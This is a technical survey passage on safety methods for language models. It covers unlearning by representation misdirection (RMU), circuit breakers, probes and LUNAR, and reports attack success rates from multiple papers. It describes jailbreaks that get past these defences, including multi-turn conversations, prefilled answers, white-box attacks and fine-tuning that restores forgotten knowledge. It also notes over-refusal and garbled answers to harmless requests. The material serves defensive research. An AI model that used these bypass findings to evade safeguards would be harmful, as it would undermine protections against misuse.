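Li and colleagues attribute the effect to later layers having difficulty processing unusually long vectors. In Yi-34B, representations of hazardous text became much longer after about 200 updates, while those of harmless text on related subjects stayed about the same length. The difficulty probably arises because models of this kind rescale each representation to a standard length before a layer processes it. If a remnant of the original signal has length 1 beside a vector of length 300, rescaling leaves the remnant at about a three-hundredth of the input's length.

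Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyzed how changing representations at the chosen layer affects the model's output. If training succeeds, every forget-set token's representation at that layer is c·u plus a small error. The next-token scores are then roughly what the later layers compute from c·u, regardless of the question. The researchers expected this to make the model less confident. To check, they gave Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest token score at each of the first 30 generation steps. These scores were generally lower and more tightly clustered after RMU.

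Their mathematical argument about c is less convincing. They treat c·u as a random quantity that varies more as c grows, but a developer draws u only once. The variation they calculate is therefore between models trained with different draws of u, and it does not make any one model's answers more random.

The same analysis suggests why RMU resists some automated attacks. These attacks choose which tokens to add to a prompt by estimating how much each one would change the answer. If every token leads to c·u, the estimates are close to zero and don't help choose tokens. In Li and colleagues' test, an attack of this kind succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed against the RMU version. They tried only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The explanation also does not apply to attacks that work without such estimates.

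Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, connect RMU to statistical independence. They start by splitting the forget term into two parts. If z is a forget-set token's representation and z̄ is the average of all of them, then

mean ‖z − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + mean ‖z − z̄‖²

The loss has two parts: the distance from the average representation to the target, and the spread around that average. Two tokens at (5, 2, 4) and (3, 2, 4) have an average equal to the target, (4, 2, 4), so the first part is 0. The second part is 1, and later layers can still respond differently to the two tokens. The loss reaches 0 only when all the representations are identical.

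Shkabrii and colleagues then measure how much a representation reveals about the next token, using the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). With suitable settings, this number is 0 exactly when the representation and the token are statistically independent. They prove two bounds:

HSIC ≤ K² × p × mean ‖z − c·u‖²

excess memorisation ≤ C × √HSIC

K limits how quickly the features used by HSIC change as a representation moves, and p is the share of the most common token in the batch. Excess memorisation is the fraction of forget-set tokens the model predicts correctly, minus the fraction it would get right by guessing (about 1% on TOFU). C is larger when nearby representations lead to different predictions. Together, the bounds mean that a small RMU loss limits how much of the forgotten text the model can reproduce, as long as C does not grow too much.

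One invented author in TOFU has a father who was a florist and a mother who was a game developer. If RMU moves the representations of questions about each parent's occupation to the same vector, the later layers can only produce the same answer to both questions, or no answer.

The bounds apply to representations at the last layer, while RMU usually acts much earlier. If the representations became identical at layer 7, they would stay identical in later layers. In practice, small differences remain, and those layers could amplify them.

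These explanations differ on whether length matters. The HSIC bound holds for any c, even 0, so in theory RMU could work by making all the representations identical without making them longer. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that making the representations longer can be enough without making them identical, at least for multiple-choice questions. The paper tests a variant with the target h₀ + c·u, which adds the same long vector to each token's old representation and so preserves the differences between questions. Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score still fell from 54.4% to 25.6%. In a similar run, the cosine between the old and new representations (their inner product after scaling both to length 1) was only 0.11. If the added vector was at right angles to the old representation, it must have been about nine times as long. Standard RMU both lengthens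 the representations and makes them more alike, so we can't tell from its results which effect matters more.

Adding a long vector to every representation would not be a useful safeguard. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues added a vector for truthfulness while the model was running, without training, the WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed the same or both fell. Making the shift depend on the subject requires training.

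### Why the vector is random but fixed

If a developer drew a new random vector at every update, each update would pull the representations towards a different target, and the pulls would largely cancel out. The point with the smallest average squared distance to many targets is their average, and the average of vectors spread evenly over all directions is zero. For the variant that adds c·u to the old representation, the average target would therefore be the old representation itself, and the average squared distance would be smallest if the representation didn't change.

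Dang, Nguyen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with a fixed target vector, but only to 53.1% with a new vector at each update. In the second case, the cosine between the model's old and new representations was 0.98.

The cancellation would probably be weaker in standard RMU, because the entries of its random vector u are never negative. Two high-dimensional vectors drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75, so their average is far from zero. Even so, a fixed vector gives every update the same target. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an online analysis of the Zephyr model, also describes u as constant throughout training.

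A random direction is useful because it is unlikely to stand for anything. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles (orthogonal) to any particular concept vector. Their inner product is a sum of thousands of small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues prove that if u is equally likely to point in any direction and v is a concept vector of length 1, then

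probability that |u·v| ≤ ε is at least 1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

where d is the number of dimensions and ε is not too small. Zephyr-7B's representations have 4,096 dimensions. With ε = 0.1, the chance of a larger overlap is less than 3 in a billion. Even with a million concept vectors, the chance that u overlaps any of them by more than 0.1 is at most about 0.3%. In three dimensions, by contrast, a random vector overlaps a given concept vector by more than 0.1 in 90% of cases.

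The proof does not quite cover the vector that Li and colleagues used, since vectors with no negative entries all point partly along (1, 1, …, 1). The conclusion should still hold for concepts that have little overlap with that direction. A developer could avoid the problem by allowing negative entries.

### Adaptive RMU

Representations tend to get longer as they pass through a model, because each layer adds to the residual stream, so a value of c that is large at layer 7 may be small at layer 20. Dang, Pham and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31 with c fixed at 6.5. The method worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31, where the representations were already longer than 6.5 and their length did not change during training.

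The loss alone does not explain this failure, since it penalises vectors that are too long as well as too short. A possible reason is that the residual stream makes representations easier to lengthen than to shorten. The trained layers can lengthen them all by adding one common vector, but shortening them would require cancelling what the earlier layers had added, which differs for every token. A short target would also do little to mask the original signal. Dang, Pham and colleagues also found that later layers were less sensitive to noise, so a disturbance has to be larger there to have the same effect.

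Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original representation's length:

target = β × ‖h₀‖ × u

With β = 5, the value used for the main results, a forget-set representation of length 2 has a target of length 10, and one of length 20 has a target of length 100. The direction u is still the same for every text. The developer has to choose β by trial and error, but does not need to find a separate c for each layer.

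Across layers 11 to 31 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 percentage points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6 points more. The choice of layer still mattered. In Llama-3-8B, Adaptive RMU brought biology accuracy below 40% at only 8 of the 29 layers tested. In Yi-6B, accuracy was about 26% after training at layer 7 or layer 9 but 63.3% after training at layer 8, almost the same as before training. The length of the target therefore cannot be the only factor in whether training succeeds.

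The results also depend on the retain set. When Dang, Pham and colleagues replaced Wikitext with harmless texts on biology and computing, Adaptive RMU had almost no effect at most layers of Zephyr-7B. At layers 6 and 10, two of those where it did work, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to about 30%. The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary between the forget and retain sets.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

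The table shows accuracy before and after training, with WMDP figures averaged across the biology and cybersecurity scores. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used the variant that adds c·u to the old representation, so they tested the random target but did not exactly replicate RMU.

| Source | Method | Model | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | RMU | Zephyr-7B | 53.9 → 29.7 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
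| | RMU | Yi-34B | 62.5 → 29.9 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| | RMU | Mixtral-8x7B | 63.4 → 32.4 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024 | RMU | Zephyr-7B | 53.6 → 28.8 | 58.1 → 56.8 |
| | Adaptive RMU | Zephyr-7B | 53.6 → 25.1 | 58.1 → 55.0 |
| | Adaptive RMU | Llama-3-8B | 57.6 → 28.1 | 62.0 → 60.0 |
| Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Added random vector | Zephyr-7B | 54.4 → 25.6 | 58.4 → 55.9 |
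| | Added random vector | Mistral-7B | 55.7 → 25.5 | 59.6 → 53.6 |
| | Added random vector | Llama-3-8B | 58.7 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 62.7 |
| | Added random vector | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.4 → 58.8 | 71.8 → 69.0 |

A second team using RMU on Zephyr-7B obtained nearly the same scores as the original work. Methods that pushed WMDP scores closer to chance (25%) also removed more general knowledge. Random targets do not work equally well on every model. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 5.6 points on WMDP, perhaps because the settings did not suit it.

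### RMU and the five requirements

The evidence for coverage is strongest on the training texts. As Dang, Pham and colleagues increased c, the cosine between u and the forget-set representations rose until most values were close to 1, which confirms that RMU moves those representations to its target. The representation of a new question may not move as far. Reisizadeh and colleagues found leaks by sampling repeatedly from an RMU model, which shows that coverage is incomplete.

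RMU is less selective than its MMLU scores suggest. Li and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Shkabrii and colleagues set a stricter test with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The goal was to remove the occupations of 256 people from the model but keep their majors. With RMU, accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Their method, which makes representations independent of the next token without making them identical, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%.

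Some of the damage comes from individual words. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is highly sensitive to keywords and distorts the representations of all tokens that follow a hazardous concept in the prompt. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single forget-set word in a harmless question can disrupt the model's behaviour. More selective variants, such as the one in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), might reduce this problem.

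Damage can also appear in tasks unrelated to the forget set. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with a random vector, then asked it to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one run, 93.2% of its answers to positive sentences were neither "positive" nor "negative", compared with 0% before training. In a separate run with negative sentences, only 0.5% of answers were invalid. A good result from one run may not carry over to the next, so developers should test each trained model.

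RMU does not meet the persistence requirement if the permitted changes include fine-tuning on the forget set. Li and colleagues found that this fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity score. They acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers.

The target is almost always harmless, because a random vector is unlikely to represent another dangerous subject and the later layers cannot turn it into useful instructions. The output is often incoherent for the same reason. In the attack on Yi-34B, the RMU model's reply to the biology prompt was little more than the words "A" and "More", repeated over several lines. Li and colleagues' test of conversation quality does not detect this problem because it uses ordinary questions, and Zephyr-7B's score on it fell only from 7.33 to 7.10. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues obtained similarly low WMDP scores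 with vectors that represent concepts such as refusal, so a developer can suppress the knowledge without making the model produce gibberish.

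## Turning representations away from their original direction

RMU moves the representation of every harmful text to the same random vector, whose length the developer has to find by trial and error. Representation Rerouting, a method from Zou and colleagues, has no fixed target, so the developer doesn't have to choose a vector or its length. It trains a model until its representation of a harmful text is at right angles to the original model's representation of the same text. Zou and colleagues use the term "circuit breakers" for the wider family of methods that interrupt a model as it begins to produce a harmful answer.

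Circuit breakers aim to stop harmful answers of any kind, including threats and scams that need no specialist knowledge, whereas RMU targets a subject such as virology. A model with circuit breakers may therefore still answer an exam question on virology.

### Representation Rerouting step by step

The circuit breaker set replaces the forget set. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any example that closely resembled a HarmBench request, to keep the later test fair. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that models tend to refuse because the questions sound dangerous.

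A model that already refuses harmful requests, such as Llama-3-8B, needs two additions to its training data. A harmful request puts such a model into a refusing state, so the training examples may never evoke the harmful state that the developer wants to change. Zou and colleagues therefore added harmful answers without the requests, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. They also added refusals to the retain set to protect the model's existing behaviour. Without these refusals, the success rate fell to 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

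Each set has its own loss. With h and h₀ again standing for a token's new and original representations,

rerouting loss = mean over circuit breaker tokens of ReLU(cos(h, h₀))

retain loss = mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h − h₀‖

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The table shows both losses for a token whose old representation was (3, 4). Every vector in it has length 5, so the cosine is the inner product divided by 25. The rerouting loss applies if the token comes from a harmful text, and the retain loss applies if it comes from a harmless one.

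| New vector | Inner product with (3, 4) | Cosine | Angle | Rerouting loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | 16° | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 90° | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | 180° | 0 | 10 |

Moving the vector from (3, 4) to (4, 3) turns it by only 16°, so the rerouting loss hardly changes. At (4, −3), the vector is perpendicular to the original, so the loss is zero and no longer changes the vector. Without ReLU, the loss would keep falling until the vector reached (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the original. That would be a poor place to stop because the original can still be identified from its opposite.

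The cosine ignores length, so (40, −30) would also have a loss of zero. Zou and colleagues still found that representations often became much longer once the circuit breaker took effect. As with RMU, adding a long vector is probably easier than cancelling the output of earlier layers. Adding (40, −30) to (3, 4) gives (43, −26), which has a cosine of only 0.1 with the original, although the original is still part of the sum. In practice, circuit breakers may therefore work partly as RMU does, by adding a much larger vector to the original representation without removing it.

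Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples from each set.
2. Run both the original model and the model in training on them, and record the representations at layers 10 and 20.
3. Multiply the rerouting loss by α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss by α·t/2T, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps, and add the results.
4. Update the adapter to reduce this sum.

For Llama-3-8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The weight on the rerouting loss therefore fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on the retain loss rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. The retain loss matters little at first because the model has barely changed. Later it repairs the damage that rerouting has done to the model's handling of harmless text.

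Zou and colleagues put low-rank adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20 and left the later layers unchanged. Those later layers are never trained to process the rerouted representations, which probably helps explain why the output turns into nonsense. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why not use RMU's loss?

Zou and colleagues also tried random targets. On Llama-3-8B, training failed to converge with RMU's loss, and also with a new random vector at each step when the vectors could point in any direction. Using new random vectors with only positive entries, whose pulls do not fully cancel, worked, but the average attack success rate was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss.

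On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss converged and gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). Zou and colleagues note that RMU's target length needs extensive tuning, so the failure on Llama-3 may reflect a poor choice of length rather than a general problem with the loss.

### The argument for covering unseen prompts

The claim that circuit breakers also cover prompts nobody has tried yet rests on four premises:

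1. Many different prompts can elicit the same harmful answer, so a developer cannot list them all.
2. Whatever the prompt, the model passes through representations of harmful content while it writes the answer.
3. These representations are similar enough across harmful answers for a limited set of examples to capture them.
4. Turning the representations away from their original direction stops the answer.

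Nobody seriously disputes that many prompts can lead to the same answer, but the other premises need evidence.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined whether models represent harm while they write. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they averaged the representations of each answer's first 32 tokens and found a direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. They then tested three kinds of attack. One kind kept the model from representing the prompt as harmful, but the model still represented its answer as harmful about as strongly as it would an ordinary harmful answer. Under another kind, the answer's representation was distinguishable from that of harmless text but only weakly harmful. The premise about harmful representations therefore holds better for some attacks than for others.

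Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) report a clearer exception in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. Against the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, 54.2% of attempts made through long conversations succeeded, and the model represented the harmful answers they examined as mostly benign. The model's internal state as it produces an answer thus depends on the preceding conversation as well as on the answer's own words. This contradicts Zou and colleagues' claim that the state is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", although they limited their results to single-turn conversations.

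Training on a limited set of examples protects best against similar harms, but training on some categories generalizes better than training on others. Zou and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3 model on each of six categories of harm. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, gave more protection against the other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral-7B.

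Different kinds of harmful answer also seem to rely on some of the same weights inside the model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that supported harmful answers but mattered little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. These were only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Removing the weights identified from malware answers also made the model much less able to produce hate speech or instructions for physical harm.

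Two of their other findings limit what this means for redirection. The harmful-answer weights were clearly separable mainly in models with safety training. A Mistral-7B model without such training showed no separation once the researchers disabled its refusals. They also could not isolate factual knowledge with the same method. Circuit breakers may therefore generalise well because they act on the *production* of harmful answers. There is less reason to expect one shared mechanism when a method targets a body of knowledge.

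For the last premise, Zou and colleagues tracked the cosine between old and new representations while Llama-3-8B processed the opening words of a harmful answer. The cosine dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had written any text of its own. In a similar test on Mistral-7B, the drop came only after the model had started writing. They describe this as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and then switching to meaningless text before it reveals anything harmful.

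Redirecting harmful representations does not guarantee that a model will stop giving harmful answers, however. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training with Honeypots* that a model could learn to shift or disguise these representations without making the harmful words much less likely. Their version of circuit breakers adds a penalty whenever a harmful answer remains too probable.

### Results in 2024

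The table shows Zou and colleagues' results before and after Representation Rerouting. The first five rows give the share of harmful HarmBench requests that each model fulfilled.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Tester had already begun the answer | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Another model reworded the request | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
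| Request in another language | 34.1% → 7.3% | 19.3% → 3.5% |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench) | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 → 65.4 | 68.8 → 68.3 |
| Refusals of harmless WildChat requests | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

The improvement was especially large when the tester had written the start of the model's answer. This fits the argument for circuit breakers, because refusal training mostly affects how an answer starts, while rerouting can act at any token. Protection was weakest against reworded requests, which still succeeded almost a quarter of the time on Mistral-7B.

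Circuit breakers also did better overall than adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. An adversarially trained Mistral-7B resisted the attack used in its training better than the rerouted model did, with an attack success rate of 7.8% compared with 11.2%. But its average attack success rate over all ten settings was 31.7%, it scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, and it refused 10.6% of the harmless requests.

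The refusal figures come from 500 harmless requests, so refusals on Llama-3-8B rose from about 11 to 31. For the rerouted models, Zou and colleagues counted improbable text as a refusal, along with answers containing refusal phrases, because a garbled answer does not contain the words "I'm sorry". Ordinary users would therefore have received some mixture of refusals and garbled text.

Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Cygnet gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten settings, and the attack success rate in the tenth was 7.9%. Its score on the knowledge and reasoning tests rose from 68.8 to 71.9. The paper describes the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the average fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48. The results also do not show how much of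 the improvement came from the circuit breakers.

The method also worked on a model that reads both pictures and text. Zou and colleagues added harmful examples with images to the training data and applied the rerouting loss at layer 16. They then tested the model on 133 harmful requests with images. When they altered the images to provoke compliance, the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the rerouted model with 14.3%. Instructing the original model to refuse unsafe requests did not help against this attack, and it complied with 96.2%. The rerouted model's scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding stayed within half a point of the original's.

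Zou and colleagues also tested AI agents, which act by calling functions such as "send email". They wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and added function calls to both training sets. Llama-3-8B carried out 58% of the requests before rerouting and 8% afterwards. When forced to begin its response with a function call, it carried out 82% before and 14% afterwards. Its score on a test of ordinary function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0. The requests were mostly for single actions, so the results provide little evidence about agents that work on a task for hours.

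### Reading representations instead of changing them

If harmful answers have recognisable representations, a developer could watch for them. Zou and colleagues tested this alternative by training probes, small classifiers that read the model's representations, on the same two datasets. The probe checks every token of the answer. If it flags any token as harmful, the system stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal. Zou and colleagues set the threshold so that the probes would stop about as many harmless conversations as the rerouted models refused.

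| Average attack success over five settings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Representation Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting had the best averages, but the more complex probe came close on Mistral-7B and did better in two of the five settings. The test was also easier for the probes because the attacks were not designed to deceive them. A real attacker who knew about a probe might try to deceive it.

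Probes produce a clear refusal instead of nonsense. But they leave the model's weights unchanged, so like external filters, they offer no protection once someone else has the weights. A developer who keeps the model on its own servers could use both probes and circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when a circuit breaker has taken effect, then stopping the garbled answer and telling the user that the request seems harmful.

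### Later tests of robustness

Soon after the original paper, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) strengthened one of that paper's tests. Both released models then gave harmful answers to 100% of the requests, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% originally. The test requires direct access to the model, so the result matters most for models whose weights are public.

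Simko and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker models and tested them with an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts. The measured attack success rate depended heavily on which automated judge scored the answers. For Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, it was 98.0% with one judge, 38.1% with the HarmBench judge, and 12.7% with a judge instructed to look for usable harmful guidance.

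Some of this disagreement arises because many judges score an answer more on its style than on its usefulness. When Simko and colleagues wrote answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately useless, a group of standard judges flagged 91% of them. The judge that measures usable guidance is probably closer to what matters for safety. By this measure, circuit breakers reduced successful attacks from 66.3% to 12.7% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 60.0% to 44.4% on the newer Qwen-3-8B.

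Simko and colleagues then used the useless answers, which they call honeypots, as training data. They trained the model to avoid both honeypots and truly harmful answers, but to prefer honeypots if it gave either. On Qwen-3-8B, this training lowered the share of attacks that produced usable guidance from 44.4% to 8.3%. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the share from 12.7% to 20.0%, perhaps because they had chosen the settings using a different attack.

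### Conversation quality and garbled answers

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers scored about 0.76 points higher on MT-Bench than the original model, though safety training usually lowers such scores slightly. When they retrained the model with the official recipe, its score fell by 0.18.

They traced the gain to a setting that defines which marker ends an answer. The released model used a different marker from the original, and it often kept writing after its answer was complete. In 75% of its responses it generated further turns of the conversation, and its first answers were 58% longer on average. The automated judge seems to have rated longer answers as more thorough. On one programming question, both models wrote the same code, but the judge gave the original 5 out of 10 and the released model 9. The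 retrained model generated no extra turns, so its small loss is the better estimate of how much circuit breakers reduce performance in ordinary conversation.

The retrained models did much worse on harmless requests that sound harmful. On a benchmark of such requests, the retrained Llama-3 model gave garbled answers 77.1% of the time and the retrained Mistral model 22.1%. Many of Llama-3's garbled answers must have replaced refusals rather than useful answers, since its explicit refusals fell by 48.6 percentage points. Even so, a tester who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model had become more helpful.

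### Long conversations and reasoning models

The original training examples were single exchanges, so an obvious remedy for failures in long conversations is to train on conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-8B in *X-Boundary*. The success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, but the average refusal rate on four sets of harmless requests rose from 9% to 35%. They found that the model's representations of some harmless questions, such as one about the health effects of a drug, were mixed in with those of harmful ones, so rerouting disturbed both.

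X-Boundary adds a third loss that trains the model's representations of refusals to be at right angles to its representations of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Because most harmful representations end up near the refusals, this also separates the harmful representations from those of the harmless questions. The attack success rate stayed at 16.5%, while the average refusal rate fell to 15%. Much of the drop in selectivity was therefore avoidable, though the model still refused more harmless requests than it had before any of this training.

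Results were less consistent on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) applied circuit breakers to four such models in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*. The table shows the share of harmful answers to the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and accuracy on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

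| Model | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 33% → 2% | 88% → 85% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 45% → 47% | 92% → 92% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% → 41% | 93% → 85% |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 23% → 17% | 94% → 86% |

Only the Llama-based model became much safer. Li and colleagues suggest that its answers were similar in style to the circuit breaker examples, while those of the other three models, all based on Qwen, were not. If so, protection depends on how closely the training examples match a model's style as well as on the kinds of harm they include, and a developer would need to build a new circuit breaker set from each model's own harmful answers.

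### Successors with a chosen destination

Some later methods still move harmful representations but change the loss. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduces one such method, RepBend, and reports reductions in attack success of up to 95%. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses contrastive training, which places similar examples close together and different ones far apart. In its tests, the ranking of methods depended on the configuration. In one, attacks succeeded 51% of the time against circuit breakers, 34% against RepBend and 24% against the full contrastive method. In another, circuit breakers did best, with attacks succeeding 27% of the time, compared with 37% for RepBend and 29% for the full contrastive method.

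Both successors also had side effects when Wertheizer and colleagues retrained them. RepBend raised refusals of harmless but harmful-sounding requests by 9 to 10 percentage points. The contrastive method garbled 28.4% of the answers to such requests on Llama-3 and 33.6% on Mistral, where it also lowered the MMLU score by 32.3 points.

Other successors to Representation Rerouting specify where harmful representations should move, which it leaves open. AnchorRep, proposed by Wertheizer and colleagues, makes the pattern of similarities among a model's harmful representations unlike the pattern in a second, frozen model, and pulls those representations towards a refusal direction. Across five models, it reduced the success rate of attacks developed on other models to 1.1% or less without garbling harmless answers. Attacks aimed directly at the protected models succeeded more often, reaching a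 42% success rate in one test on Llama-3. Chua and colleagues train a model so that its harm and refusal directions become active together, both when it reads a prompt and while it writes an answer. This cut average attack success by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

SafeReAct, from Li and colleagues, uses an altered copy of the model as the target for redirection. They create the copy by removing the neurons most important for reasoning, which makes it less capable but safer. They then train the full model so that its representations of harmful requests match the copy's. On the four reasoning models in the table above, this reduced harmful answers to 1% or less, and accuracy in mathematics fell by no more than two points.

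## Sending representations to a refusal or an "I don't know"

A model that declines some questions already has internal states that lead to a polite, coherent reply. In *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present LUNAR, which aims to redirect the model to those states when it starts to use knowledge it should have forgotten, so that it responds as it does to a question it cannot answer. They use the term "controllability" for the model's ability to say it doesn't know in fluent words that fit the question.

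### How LUNAR works

Besides a forget set and a retain set, LUNAR needs reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds. The first is harmful requests, which work if safety training has taught the model to refuse them. The second, for models without that training, is a set of 200 questions written by GPT-4 about things that do not exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Recent models tend to reply to these questions that they have no such information.

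The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the reference prompts and the forget set, and average each group's representations at every layer under consideration.
2. Subtract the forget-set average from the reference average. The result, r, is the unlearning vector.
3. Choose the layer at which adding r produces the best refusals.
4. Train that layer's down-projection matrix to shift forget-set representations by r and leave retain-set representations where they were.

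The last step uses a single loss:

loss = mean over training tokens of ‖a − a′‖²

where a′ = a₀ + r for forget-set tokens and a′ = a₀ for retain-set tokens

Here a is a token's representation in the model during training, and a₀ is its representation in the original model. Shen and colleagues used the whole forget set and an equal number of randomly chosen retain-set examples. RMU requires the developer to tune the target's length, but in this method the distance between the two averages determines it.

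Researchers usually subtract averages to compare opposites, such as altruistic and selfish answers, but a question about a contract and a question about an imaginary sport are not opposites. Shen and colleagues conjectured that the groups don't need to be, because adding the difference between the averages of any two groups of prompts can move a representation from one group's region to the other's. LUNAR's results support this conjecture, at least when the model declines the prompts in one group.

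The method also takes little computation because every weight before the chosen matrix stays frozen. The matrix's inputs never change, so the developer needs to compute them only once. Shen and colleagues estimate that this cuts total computation by a factor of about 20 compared with methods that run the full model throughout training.

### An example with two dimensions

Suppose the matrix's output is the whole representation. Two forget-set questions have the representations (5, 1) and (3, 1), which average (4, 1). The reference prompts average (0, 4). The unlearning vector is therefore (0, 4) − (4, 1) = (−4, 3), which has length 5.

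The original matrix has the rows (4, 1) and (1, 0). It turns the input (1, 1) into 1 × (4, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (5, 1).

| Example | Matrix input | Original output | Wanted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set question A | (1, 1) | (5, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Forget-set question B | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (−1, 4) |
| Retain-set question | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

LUNAR's formula for the best weights is W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA, where the rows of H are the three inputs and the rows of A are the three wanted outputs. Here HᵀH has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and HᵀA has the rows (0, 8) and (3, 0). If we ignore λ, the formula divides the first row of HᵀA by 2 and the second by 3, so the new matrix W has the rows (0, 4) and (1, 0). It produces all three wanted outputs exactly, turning (1, 1) into (1, 4) and (1, −1) into (−1, 4), and still turning (0, 1) into (1, 0).

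LUNAR moves the whole group together, so questions A and B are still 2 apart, and whatever distinguished them is still in their representations. RMU would have moved both to the same point.

Suppose that, in this example, a harmless question from neither set has the input (1, 0). Its output moves from (4, 1) to (0, 4), the average for prompts that the model declines, so the model would probably decline this question too. The retain set therefore needs questions that closely resemble those in the forget set.

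For a real matrix, the computation required by the exact formula grows with the cube of the input length, so Shen and colleagues used gradient descent instead. They prove that the loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

### Choosing the layer

Earlier researchers scored refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or by measuring the probability that an answer begins with "I". A phrase search does not check whether the answer makes sense. Maximising the probability of "I" sometimes produced answers that contained little besides the word "I".

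Shen and colleagues compare whole answers instead. For each layer, they measure the similarity in meaning (s₁) between the model's answers to forget-set questions and a list of good replies, such as an apology for not having the information. They also measure the answers' similarity (s₂) to replies that give the wrong reason, such as that the question is dangerous or unethical. They choose the layer with the largest s₁ − s₂. The second score matters most when the reference prompts are harmful requests, since a model might otherwise tell a user that asking for a contract's date is unethical.

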